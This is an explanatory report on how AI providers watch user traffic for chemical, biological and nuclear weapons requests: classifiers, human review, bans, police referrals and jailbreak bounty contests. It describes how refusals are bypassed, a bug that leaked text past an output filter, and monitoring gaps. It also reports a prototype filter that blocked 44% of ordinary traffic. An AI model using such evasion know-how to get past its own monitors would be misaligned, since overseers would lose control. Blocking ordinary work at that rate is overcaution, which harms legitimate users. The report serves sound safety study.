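# Monitoring AI users' requests for weapons misuse: detection, gaps, account bans and bounties

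## How AI companies look for weapons requests in user traffic

AI companies check what people ask their models and what the models answer. OpenAI does this for ChatGPT and Anthropic for Claude, looking for fraud, malware, child abuse material, planned violence and other misuse. A small part of this work is finding requests whose answers could help someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon.

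A provider is a company that runs an AI model and serves it to users, directly or through other firms. An exchange is one user message together with the model's reply. A classifier is a program that scores text for how likely it is to belong to a forbidden category, and a flag is its signal that an exchange needs blocking or further review. Software does nearly all of the first reading because there is too much traffic for people to read. Anthropic wrote in *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) that its classifiers have to handle trillions of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text).

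Most public knowledge of these systems comes from the providers, who deliberately withhold some information. They have published the outline of their systems but few of the exact settings. Anthropic redacted parts of its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), and OpenAI withheld details that could help people bypass its safeguards when it published *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025).

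### Why CBRN, and why universal jailbreaks

AI providers forbid many uses, but they build their most extensive safeguards around chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, because one success could be catastrophic and models have started to be useful there. Anthropic and OpenAI both worry about people who have the intent but lack the skill, so they set their warning thresholds at help for beginners. Anthropic's threshold, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), is a model that can significantly assist people with a basic science or engineering background in obtaining, producing or deploying such weapons. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology is similar and covers models that can give meaningful assistance to novices with basic relevant training. OpenAI concedes that access to laboratories and materials is still a barrier for novices, though not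 an absolute one, and Anthropic calls the danger "uncertain and not yet empirically established".

By August 2026, beginners were no longer the only concern. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Anthropic also cited the US intelligence community's judgement that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

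Classifiers can cover fewer kinds of weapons than the term CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) suggests. The new blocking classifiers that Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 at first covered only biological weapons.

The emphasis on jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards are meant to prevent, comes from how Anthropic expects a beginner would use a model to build a weapon. After consulting biosecurity specialists, Anthropic concluded that the work takes a lot of knowledge and fails often, so a beginner would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. A single fact would be little help. Anthropic gives the example of the chemical formula of sarin, a nerve agent. Its safeguards often block questions about the formula, but that is not their purpose. The beginner would need a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets past the safeguards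 on most or all forbidden questions in a field. The strategy would also have to leave the answers accurate and detailed, which many jailbreaks fail to do.

Universal jailbreaks matter so much because they remove the protection that comes from checking every exchange. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector has a 50% chance of catching each harmful exchange, independent of the others. Someone who needs twenty answers then has about one chance in a million of never being detected. But a universal jailbreak that gets past the detector once will probably get past it the other nineteen times.

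Anthropic admits that someone might get a good plan from a model in one short session and carry it out without further help. It has left such cases out of its main analysis for now and rates its protection against them as weaker.

### One request, layer by layer

Take an invented user who asks a chatbot why the virus in their cell cultures keeps dying off and wants the protocol repaired.

The first safeguard is the model's training. OpenAI trains its models to refuse explicitly harmful requests. For dual-use requests, which could serve beneficial or harmful ends, the models explain the science in general terms but withhold step-by-step instructions and laboratory troubleshooting. This user would probably get some general virology but not a corrected protocol. Refusal alone is a weak barrier. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that publicly known universal jailbreaks bypassed the refusals of most models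 at the time, which is why companies also put separate programs around the model.

Those programs block requests and replies in real time. Anthropic's blocking classifiers are themselves language models that score both the user's messages and the model's replies. Checking the reply helps because a disguised question can look harmless even when its answer does not. After a flag, OpenAI's system blocks the response and starts an automated review. Anthropic can add hidden instructions that steer the reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it altogether. With Fable 5, the system hands the request to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability, so the user with the dying cultures might still get an answer, but from a weaker model. The check must be fast enough for users and cheap enough for the provider, which limits how thorough it can be.

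Offline monitoring, the analysis of stored exchanges, is less constrained. Anthropic uses more powerful and more accurate classifiers here, but they run only after the answer has been sent. Offline analysis can also cover several exchanges at once. For cyber misuse, and for models that operate a computer, Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and then looks for patterns in the summaries across an account. The question about the cultures, which means little by itself, would be more significant after three weeks of questions about how to obtain a restricted pathogen. Within the limits of privacy and data-retention rules, Anthropic also uses offline monitoring to estimate how often the real-time layer misses harmful exchanges and how often it blocks harmless ones.

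Human reviewers then look at some of the flagged exchanges. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives the fullest account of this stage, though it covers violence in general rather than weapons research in particular. Trained reviewers examine the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time, because the automated systems may pick up a signal without capturing the user's intent. The reviewers can dismiss the case, find a breach of the rules, or pass it up for closer investigation. OpenAI has published less about biology, where it says human review happens "when needed".

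If the reviewers find a breach, the provider can warn the user, restrict their access or terminate the account, and OpenAI weighs the severity of the violation and any earlier ones, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026). A ban may extend to the same person's other accounts, and users can appeal. OpenAI has since added a step short of a ban. It can make GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

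The last layer is referral, in which a provider reports a user to the police or another authority. One referral led to an arrest in Florida in September 2026, though the case involved a threatened shooting and no CBRN weapon. According to the arrest report described in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office*, Anthropic's monitoring flagged a user's message to Claude, human reviewers judged it serious and told the police, and the user now faces a felony charge. Some reports don't concern an immediate threat. In Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which covers biological misuse among other harms, the company says it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate".

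Referring a user to the police is separate from responding to police requests for user data. Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2025) hands over user data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious physical injury.

These steps don't always happen in this order, since a real-time flag can go straight to a reviewer. But the basic arrangement has lasted, and a later Risk Report from Anthropic still lists real-time guards and offline monitoring for its more capable models. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, describes much the same layers at OpenAI and calls the approach commendable, adding that the real test is how the protections perform.

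### Why the topic of a question does not settle the matter

A filter that blocked every question about dangerous pathogens would be easy to build, but it would hinder a good deal of medicine. Anthropic points out that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they are trying to protect people from, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril was developed after scientists isolated the components of a snake venom that make human blood pressure crash. A skilled person with bad intentions can also disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research.

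So providers look for other cues. OpenAI looks mainly at the level of detail. As in the case of the failing cultures, it allows a general explanation but not a working protocol. Anthropic starts from a written set of rules, which it calls a constitution. The rules divide uses into those that are prohibited, those that are clearly permissible, and those in between, which could be permissible but also bear on its threat models. Anthropic generates artificial examples of all three and trains the classifier on them.

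Providers also consider who is asking. Under trusted access, a provider loosens safeguards for users or organisations it has vetted. Anthropic checks that the organisation is legitimate, has basic security and has followed the rules in the past, and it keeps monitoring after granting the exemption. This doesn't help a graduate student who has a personal account and no institution backing the application.

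Each company decides where to draw the line in the middle band, and that policy choice changes what counts as a mistake. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including a "safety margin" of questions it thought were very likely benign. It narrowed the filter in August 2026 but still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, Opus 5. Anthropic regards those subjects as within the classifier's scope, so it does not count it as an error when a vaccine researcher's harmless virology question goes to Opus 5. Two providers can therefore report different error rates just because they defined the scope differently.

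### What rarity does to a good detector

Recall is the share of harmful exchanges that a detector catches. Some researchers report its complement, the miss rate. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors built on language models, defines the miss rate as missed cases divided by all harmful cases. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that the detector wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful. Unlike recall and the false-positive rate, precision depends on how common harmful exchanges are.

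In an example with invented numbers, a provider handles 10 million exchanges, and in 10 of them the user seeks help with a weapon. The provider's detector has 90% recall, so it catches 9 of the 10. Its false-positive rate is 0.05%, so it also flags about 5,000 of the 9,999,990 harmless exchanges. Of the roughly 5,009 flagged exchanges, 9 are weapons requests, a precision of about 0.2%.

Now the provider runs a second, slower check on only the flagged exchanges. This check keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones.

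| Invented example: 10 million exchanges, 10 of them harmful | Harmful exchanges flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first check | 9 | about 5,000 | about 0.2% |
| After the second check | about 8 | about 50 | about 14% |

The second check raises precision about seventyfold but lowers overall recall from 90% to 81%. It also makes human review feasible. At five minutes a case, a reviewer would need more than 400 hours to go through the cases flagged by the first check, but only about five hours for those still flagged after the second.

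The first detector would have a precision of 99.9% on a test set in which half the examples are harmful, far higher than on the invented traffic above. This gap is a persistent problem with published results, because misuse is rare in the world but common in the datasets researchers build to study it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) therefore compares monitors by recall at a fixed limit on false positives, which it ties to how much review a provider can handle. The limit it uses is 10% of harmless cases, which would mean a million wrong flags in the invented traffic.

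Statisticians call this mistake the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict misbehaviour, gives an example in which 8 of every 100 queries are malicious, and even then only 44% of the flags are correct. The 8% includes malicious queries of every kind, and weapons requests are presumably far rarer.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports similar results for programs that try to spot when an attacker has taken over an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. One detector that ranked cases well overall still produced about 12 false alerts for every true one when attacks made up 2% of cases. When attacks made up 0.1%, its precision, the share of alerts that were correct, was an estimated 0.4%. Precision also depended on the harmless cases. At the 2% attack rate, it was 11.7% when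 they were plainly harmless and 3.9% when they all resembled attacks.

That last result is relevant to the second check in the invented example. The second check receives 5,000 harmless exchanges that the first detector flagged as possible weapons requests, many of them presumably from people who work in biology. Ruling out 99% of those is much harder than ruling out 99% of exchanges about recipes and homework.

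All these rates describe only the traffic that a detector checks. Coverage, the share of a provider's traffic on which the monitors run, therefore limits how many harmful exchanges the provider can catch. With 90% recall and 80% coverage, a provider catches 72% of harmful exchanges if they are spread evenly across its traffic, and fewer if people seeking to misuse the model find the unmonitored part. In one such gap, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on its contractors' chats for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

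### Blocking, banning and calling the police

A classifier produces a score, and the provider decides which scores trigger which actions. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful exchanges but also flags more harmless ones. Providers are under strong pressure to lower it when one miss could be a disaster. In June 2025, OpenAI said it needed "near perfection", with human monitoring to catch what the automated systems missed, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025).

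A precision of 0.2% may be tolerable for interrupting a reply. In the invented example, one harmless exchange in 2,000 is cut off or sent to a weaker model, and the user is annoyed, rephrases the question or looks elsewhere.

The same flag is very weak grounds for closing an account. If every flagged exchange came from a different person and the provider banned them all, it would ban about 5,000 innocent users along with 9 guilty ones. Even after the second check, it would ban six innocent people for each guilty one. Suppose human reviewers then did as well as the second check, keeping 90% of the true cases and 1% of the false ones. Precision would reach about 94%, which might justify a ban, but the whole process would have missed nearly three of the ten harmful exchanges.

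Repeated flags on one account are better evidence than a single flag, but weaker evidence than they appear. A microbiologist's harmless questions resemble one another, so a classifier that wrongly flags one is likely to flag the next, and five flags may be the same mistake repeated. In such cases, a reviewer who can see the whole conversation is worth the expense.

A referral to the police needs even more certainty, because an appeal to the provider cannot undo a police visit or a criminal charge. But failing to report a user can also be harmful. Tom's Hardware reports that British Columbia has sued OpenAI for not warning police about a user who later carried out a shooting. The lawsuit alleges that the company had identified the user's account eight months before the shooting. For violence in general, OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of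 harm to others". It applies this test flexibly because a user may never mention a target, a means or a date. Anthropic's privacy policy allows disclosure when the company believes in good faith that it is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm.

Imminence is an awkward test for weapons research because, in Anthropic's own threat model, the work takes weeks or months, and someone halfway through may have no target or date to mention. OpenAI used a different standard, "egregious cases", in its post on biology but did not define it.

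## 2022 to early 2025: from general moderation to classifiers trained on written rules

OpenAI's early filters screened for abusive text, not dangerous knowledge. In August 2022 the company gave developers free access to the Moderation endpoint, a set of classifiers they could run on text from its models. The classifiers assessed whether text was sexual, hateful or violent, or promoted self-harm, according to *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022).

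The same team described the system in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022). The system had five main categories, the four above plus harassment, and none covered instructions for making a weapon. The violence category was for text that depicts or supports physical violence, such as "I will kill you", so it did not include a polite request for a laboratory protocol, even a dangerous one.

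People labelled the training examples, but it was hard to find enough that broke the rules. In a sample of user prompts, only 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats, so people labelling random prompts would see almost only harmless ones. Markov and colleagues therefore used active learning, which means they used the current version of the classifier to choose what people should label next. They took some texts at random, some because they scored high, and some because they scored near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. About 40% of the texts they chose this way broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of texts they chose at random.

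Active learning needs real users to send enough forbidden text to learn from, and no provider would want to wait until users had sent a few hundred weapons requests. Where active learning found too few examples, the team had GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, write more. That helped with the rare categories, but adding a large amount of model-written text without checking the labels made the classifier worse.

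The classifier also tended to score text by its words rather than its meaning. An early version gave "black women" a high score for hate. The team reduced the error with 69,000 artificial examples that used the same sentence patterns for hateful and harmless statements. They acknowledged that the classifier still performed poorly on typos and on text designed to fool it, which is a serious weakness if the filter has to stop people who are trying to evade it.

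OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced two new text categories for its filter. The "illicit" category covers advice on how to commit wrongdoing, such as "how to shoplift", and the second covers wrongdoing that involves violence. Both are much broader than a filter for biological or chemical weapons. The moderation endpoint is still free, and OpenAI suggests that developers use its results to block content, send it to a reviewer, or act against accounts that keep submitting flagged text.

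### Why refusals were not enough

Meanwhile, the main protection against weapons requests was the model's own training to refuse them. *Jailbroken* (2023) gave two general reasons why that training fails. First, a model is trained both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, and an attacker can write a request that makes these objectives conflict. Second, a model learns its abilities from a much wider range of text than its refusals, so it may be able to answer a request written in an unusual form that the safety training never covered.

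In May 2024, the British government's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) tested how well four publicly available models, which it did not name, resisted fairly basic attacks. It allowed five attempts at each harmful question, and every model complied at least once on almost every question. Without any attack, compliance was mostly low, though one model answered up to 28% of the harmful questions in a private set.

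AISI tested whether the jailbreaks made answers less accurate by comparing answers to harmless questions on similar subjects with and without the attacks. Accuracy did not fall much. In the same round of tests, most of the models did about as well as human experts on more than 600 chemistry and biology questions. So a user with a simple jailbreak could probably get correct answers to forbidden questions.

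Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that more refusal training did not carry over well. When they trained models on successful attacks, what the models learned on ordinary text, for example, did not reliably apply to requests involving code. They also replayed a sample of prompts from a jailbreaking contest, described below, against several versions of Claude. About 16% succeeded against a version with no refusal training and about 14% against the ordinary version. Putting a classifier in front of the model reduced the figure to 2%, and adding a second classifier on the model's replies reduced it to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low because many contestants had changed the questions so much that even a model without refusal training no longer gave the forbidden answer.

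### From written rules to training examples

Instead of searching for real examples, Sharma and colleagues generated them from a constitution, Anthropic's written rules on forbidden and permitted content. If the company learns of a new danger, it can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifier without waiting for users to send such requests.

The published example covers chemical weapons. The forbidden topics are acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering any chemical on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and getting around the controls on buying restricted chemicals. The longer list of permitted topics includes school chemistry, medicines, cleaning products, cooking and the chemistry of fireworks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's summary of the research, illustrates the distinction by noting that recipes for mustard are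 allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not.

The permitted side also includes some plainly harmful activities, such as phishing, counterfeiting and bomb-making. The researchers wanted this classifier to ignore them because it was meant to detect only requests about chemical weapons. They left those other requests to the model's refusals or to other filters.

Next, the researchers turned the rules into training examples. They used a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic trained to help but not to refuse, to write questions in every category and then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed any refusals from the answers. The researchers then created more examples by translating, paraphrasing and rewriting the existing ones in the style of known jailbreaks, often with several changes at once. This step, called augmentation, trains the classifier to recognise the same forbidden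 content in many forms, which the 2022 filter did poorly.

For the prototype, the researchers also had a model invent new attacks. Many did not get a useful answer to the forbidden question, and training on those made the classifier worse, so the researchers kept only the ones that worked. They balanced these with a nearly equal number of innocent questions about dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. Without that balance, a classifier would learn to block questions based on their subject alone. The training data also included ordinary harmless questions and answers from contractors.

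The permitted examples had a surprisingly large effect on how many attacks the classifier caught. When Sharma and colleagues trained a version without them, its robustness dropped by more than 40%. This is because a classifier that gives high scores to school chemistry needs a high threshold to avoid blocking it. Training on better examples of harmless chemistry reduces those scores, so the provider can lower the threshold and catch more attacks.

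Sharma and colleagues also found that the classifier worked better when built from a base model, which has learned from text but has not been trained as an assistant, than from a model already trained to refuse. They suspect that the refusal training interfered with the rules. For instance, a model that has learned to treat all talk of explosives as harmful would have to unlearn that before it could apply a rule that covers only chemical weapons.

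### One classifier for the question, another for the reply

The input classifier reads everything that goes to the model, including earlier parts of the conversation. The researchers wrap the conversation in a description of the task and train the classifier to complete a sentence saying whether the content is harmful.

The input and output classifiers each cover a weakness of the other. The output classifier receives only the reply, so it cannot assess a reply whose meaning depends on the question. The researchers closed this gap by training the input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication, whatever the hidden content.

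A chatbot shows its reply word by word, and users would have to wait if a classifier could judge only finished text. The output classifier therefore updates its score after every token, estimating from the text so far the probability that the whole reply will be harmful. Once the score passes the threshold, the reply stops.

The researchers train the classifier on replies labelled as harmful or harmless as a whole. After each token *t*, the classifier gives a probability *p*(*t*) that the whole reply is harmful. The penalty at that token is −log *p*(*t*) if the reply is harmful and −log(1 − *p*(*t*)) if it is harmless. Training lowers the sum of these penalties over all tokens, plus a weighted second term that keeps the classifier good at predicting the next token of ordinary text. Because the penalties start at the first token, the classifier does best if it recognises a harmful reply early.

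A provider cannot undo a decision to stop a reply. Suppose the threshold for stopping is 0.9 and the scores for a harmless reply run 0.05, 0.93, 0.10. The reply stops at the second score, so the correct third score comes too late. Later in training, the researchers therefore replace each score with the highest one so far, which turns the sequence into 0.05, 0.93, 0.93 and increases the penalty for the single spike. They introduce this change gradually because starting with it can make training unstable.

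A classifier that works this way might recognise a dangerous reply only after the user has read the dangerous part. Sharma and colleagues checked 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts, cutting each blocked reply at the point where the classifier would have stopped it. A language model compared what the user would have seen with an unrestricted answer, and judged it already harmful in 117 cases, just over 1%.

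### The prototype contest of 2024

Anthropic invited outsiders to attack an early version of its classifiers through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes. The contest began in August 2024, according to Techzine. Anthropic invited 405 of about 800 applicants, and 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Over two months they tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions about CBRN weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, with smaller payments for partial success, and paid out $95,000 in all.

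The effort is usually described as "over 3,000 hours", which is the low end of an estimate. The researchers' best estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They based it on usage logs calibrated against the hours that 69 participants reported in a survey, and they warn that participants may have overstated their hours.

To grade the answers, the researchers collected several replies to each question from a helpful-only model and made a rubric of the technical points those replies had in common. A language model then counted how many of these points each contestant's answer contained. An answer passed if it scored at least half as much as the helpful-only model's average reply. Contestants learned which of their answers had passed and could revise and resubmit each report once.

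None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, and nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers raised the standard to require the full detail of an unrestricted reply, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and the best contestant succeeded on six across all their reports. Four reports succeeded on the hardest question, and more than 30 succeeded on the easiest.

One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The researchers traced it to a software error that let contestants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. They do not count this as a failure of the classifiers, which had worked. But in a public product, the same error would still have given an attacker the forbidden text, so the whole system has to work, including the code that acts on a flag.

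Anthropic could not have released the prototype, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. In the invented example of 10 million exchanges, that rate would interrupt more than four million replies to deal with ten weapons requests. The researchers had set the thresholds to favor robustness because they first wanted to find out whether the approach could withstand skilled attackers at all. The prototype was also expensive to run, since its two classifiers were built from the same model they were guarding.

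The strictness also makes the contest result harder to interpret, because blocking more traffic stops more attacks regardless of how well a filter identifies them, and this one blocked nearly half of traffic. Sharma and colleagues later built an improved version for the same range of weapons that refused about 1.74% of traffic and stopped more of the contest's recorded attacks. But contestants never had a chance to attack the improved version, and the researchers acknowledge that old attacks may not show how well it would stop new ones.

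### A version that could be deployed

The best-known figures from the research come from another version, which covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues built its classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, expanded the part of the rules that described permitted content, and used more training data. They chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false alarms under fixed limits. One limit was that the classifiers could add no more than 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate on a collection of real conversations with several turns.

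They tested this version with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons. The classifiers cut the share of attempts that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. The researchers had deliberately left some of the attacks out of the training data. No single way of disguising the questions worked on all ten.

Unlike a human attacker, though, the generated prompts could not adapt after being blocked. At a 4.4% success rate, a person would get about one answer in 23 attempts, and could study what worked and build on it. The automated test is good for comparing two versions of a system, since both face the same attacks, but it is less useful for predicting how a system would hold up against a determined person.

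On a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic notes that the increase was not statistically significant in a sample of that size. The true increase could therefore have been somewhat higher or close to zero. Sharma and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a classifier, giving it written instructions but no special training. Every variant they tried refused more ordinary traffic and cost more to run than the trained classifiers.

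A chemist doing advanced work would have been blocked far more often than the average increase of 0.38 percentage points suggests. In 1,000 chemistry conversations from a public collection of chatbot logs, Claude itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase on general traffic. The classifiers also wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad academic test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder set of technical questions. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes. The researchers took this as a sign that the small ones did not understand enough chemistry to tell difficult questions from dangerous ones.

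The system also needed 23.7% more computation than Claude alone. Most of the text the classifiers processed was input. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges, the average input was about 19,300 tokens, because it included the earlier conversation and any documents, while the average reply was about 600. Anthropic later redesigned the system to check every exchange with less computation.

### The public demonstration of February 2025

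Anthropic ran a public demonstration for a week from 3 February 2025, using classifiers for chemical weapons to protect Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The demonstration had eight levels, each with a forbidden question, and an automated grader checked whether each answer was detailed enough to pass. Anthropic offered no prize at first, and TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system it says can stop almost all* quoted a critic who complained that the company was getting the community to do its work for free. On 5 February Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak.

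The system held for five days. According to The Decoder (2025), Jan Leike of Anthropic said on 9 February that someone had passed all eight levels but nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. By the end of the demonstration, four participants or teams had passed every level, and Anthropic judged that one had used a universal jailbreak. It called another "borderline" because the participant had to supply parts of the last answer and make substantial changes for some other questions. The other two used different jailbreaks for different questions.

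Anthropic paid the winners $55,000 in total. The two advertised prizes came to $30,000, and the company added $25,000 for the other two entries, which had passed every level but qualified for neither prize. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports the same total and the same four results.

In the public demonstration, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chat interactions. They found a universal jailbreak with about as much total effort as the earlier contestants had spent without finding one. The two results are not directly comparable because the demonstration had fewer questions, a narrower subject and a different grading system.

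Anthropic argues that the demonstration was easier for attackers than real misuse would be. Participants learned from the grader almost at once whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions, which is slow and difficult. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation it could watch for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, investigate them and update the system.

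Both points are fair, but the second depends on monitoring that the demonstration did not test. If a jailbreak works without first setting off many flags, the company has little to investigate. Someone who seriously wants a weapon may also have more time than the week participants were given, and stronger reasons to persist than a modest prize.

### What "no universal jailbreak" means

To succeed in Anthropic's 2024 contest, a single jailbreak strategy had to produce passing answers to all ten questions. Simon Willison (2025), who blogs about software and AI, was disappointed by this requirement and thought that a jailbreak for some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. The prototype had gaps by that measure, since nine reports contained answers to seven or more questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted reply.

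Anthropic set the bar high because it expects a beginner to need help with many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which someone has a 95% chance of completing each step with full help and a 50% chance with partial help. Based on the best contestant, they suppose that an attacker gets full help 60% of the time and partial help the rest, which makes the average chance per step 77%.

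The difference grows quickly with the number of steps. With ten steps, a person with full help succeeds about 60% of the time and the restricted attacker about 7%. For fifty steps, Sharma and colleagues estimate that the classifiers reduce the attacker's chances by a factor of about 100,000. They stress that this is an illustration. It assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and that the attacker cannot recover from a mistake by asking again. The same classifiers would give much less protection against a short process, or one where the attacker already knows how to do most of the steps.

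Grading is a further source of doubt, and the three tests used different standards.

| Test | Forbidden questions | What counted as an answer | Feedback to attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype contest, 2024 | 10, on CBRN weapons | At least half the rubric score of an average unrestricted reply | Which answers passed, with one chance to resubmit |
| Automated test | 10, on chemical weapons | About a quarter of the points in an unrestricted reply, at least two points, and confirmation by a grading model | None |
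| Public demonstration, 2025 | 8, on chemical weapons | Enough detail in common with an unrestricted reply, as judged by Claude | Automated result after each attempt |

The grading was in some ways too generous, because an answer could include many of the technical points on the rubric without being much use. When Sharma and colleagues read the high-scoring answers from the contest, they found that many were very long or dealt with a vaguer, more innocent version of the question, but scored well because they happened to include the right terms. They concluded that contestants had mostly succeeded by exploiting the grading rather than by getting past the classifiers. If so, the nine reports overstate what an attacker would have learned.

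Other features could have hidden real successes. Contestants could earn their money with half the detail of an unrestricted reply, so they had little reason to look for a jailbreak that gave more. In the public demonstration, the grader sometimes refused to assess an answer because of its content, which happened with about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that a better grader would have changed the result for 0.26% of all submissions, and most of the affected users tried again.

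The rubrics also measured similarity to an unguarded Claude, not whether the instructions would work in a laboratory. If the unguarded model made a mistake, the rubric could reward it, and a correct answer that used a different method could lose marks. Finding out which answers were useful would have required experts, and perhaps experiments too dangerous to run. Because of that danger, the contest used questions that Anthropic considered safe to show to hundreds of strangers. Success rates varied so much between questions that ten other questions might have produced a different result.

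The phrase "no universal jailbreak" means only that 183 people did not find one under one set of rules. One may still have existed, and participants in the demonstration found one in a related system within a week. The stronger evidence for the classifiers is how much more effort jailbreaking took. In AISI's tests of models that relied on refusals, basic attacks succeeded on almost every question within five tries. Against Anthropic's classifiers, hundreds of people worked for thousands of hours, and only one entry clearly met the standard for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic continued the search with a new bounty of up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated, unreleased version, announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

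## April to August 2025: monitoring becomes a condition of release

Until 2025, a provider could treat a weapons classifier as an optional addition to its model's refusals. That year, Anthropic and OpenAI began releasing models that they thought might help a novice make a weapon, which both had promised not to do without stronger safeguards.

Anthropic made its promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to what a model can do. A model below the CBRN threshold has to meet only the ASL-2 standard (ASL stands for AI Safety Level), which includes refusal training and some automated detection of misuse. A model that crosses the threshold has to meet the ASL-3 standard, which requires safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" it. To meet the seven criteria for this, Anthropic must map the threats, build several layers of defence, have people attack those defences,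 repair breaches quickly, monitor performance, vet trusted users, and document how models running on a partner's systems will meet the same criteria. For monitoring, it has to specify in advance what evidence would show that the risk is acceptable, and review the system's performance regularly.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. When a model reaches the "High" threshold, the company has to prepare a Safeguards Report, and an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the remaining risk and advises leadership. OpenAI promised not to release such a model until it was confident it had sufficiently reduced the risk, even if that meant delaying the launch, limiting who could use the model or turning off features.

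The companies also decide for themselves when a model has crossed a threshold, and in 2025 neither was sure that its model had. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed it, and said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests put the model below the threshold. OpenAI applied its High safeguards to ChatGPT agent without "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Both chose caution, but a company under more commercial pressure could respond to the same uncertainty by leaving the safeguards off. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) quoted the publication Transformer's remark that humanity is "relying on the good graces of AI companies".

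### April: a monitor before the rules required one

OpenAI released two models, o3 and o4-mini, on 16 April 2025. Its Safety Advisory Group had judged both below the High threshold, so the launch did not require a Safeguards Report. But OpenAI's tests showed that the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and the company thought its models were close to giving novices meaningful help. It therefore added a monitor that could block replies on biological and chemical risks. The monitor was a reasoning model, which works through a problem in text before answering.

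OpenAI described the test of this monitor in the models' system card, the document a provider publishes about a model's risks and testing. Testers spent about 1,000 hours trying to get dangerous biological help and flagged 309 conversations as unsafe. OpenAI then simulated the monitor's blocking on those conversations, and the monitor missed four, a recall of 98.7%.

That figure comes from conversations that had already finished, so nobody could rephrase a question after the monitor blocked it. OpenAI acknowledged this and said it relied on human monitoring to deal with attackers who adapt. It also gave no false-positive rate, so the monitor could have achieved some of that recall by blocking harmless biology too.

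### May: Anthropic's ASL-3 protections

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May as its first model under ASL-3. It had decided to prepare those protections after its previous leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons. Opus 4 then did clearly better on several such tasks, including some on acquiring viruses, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested.

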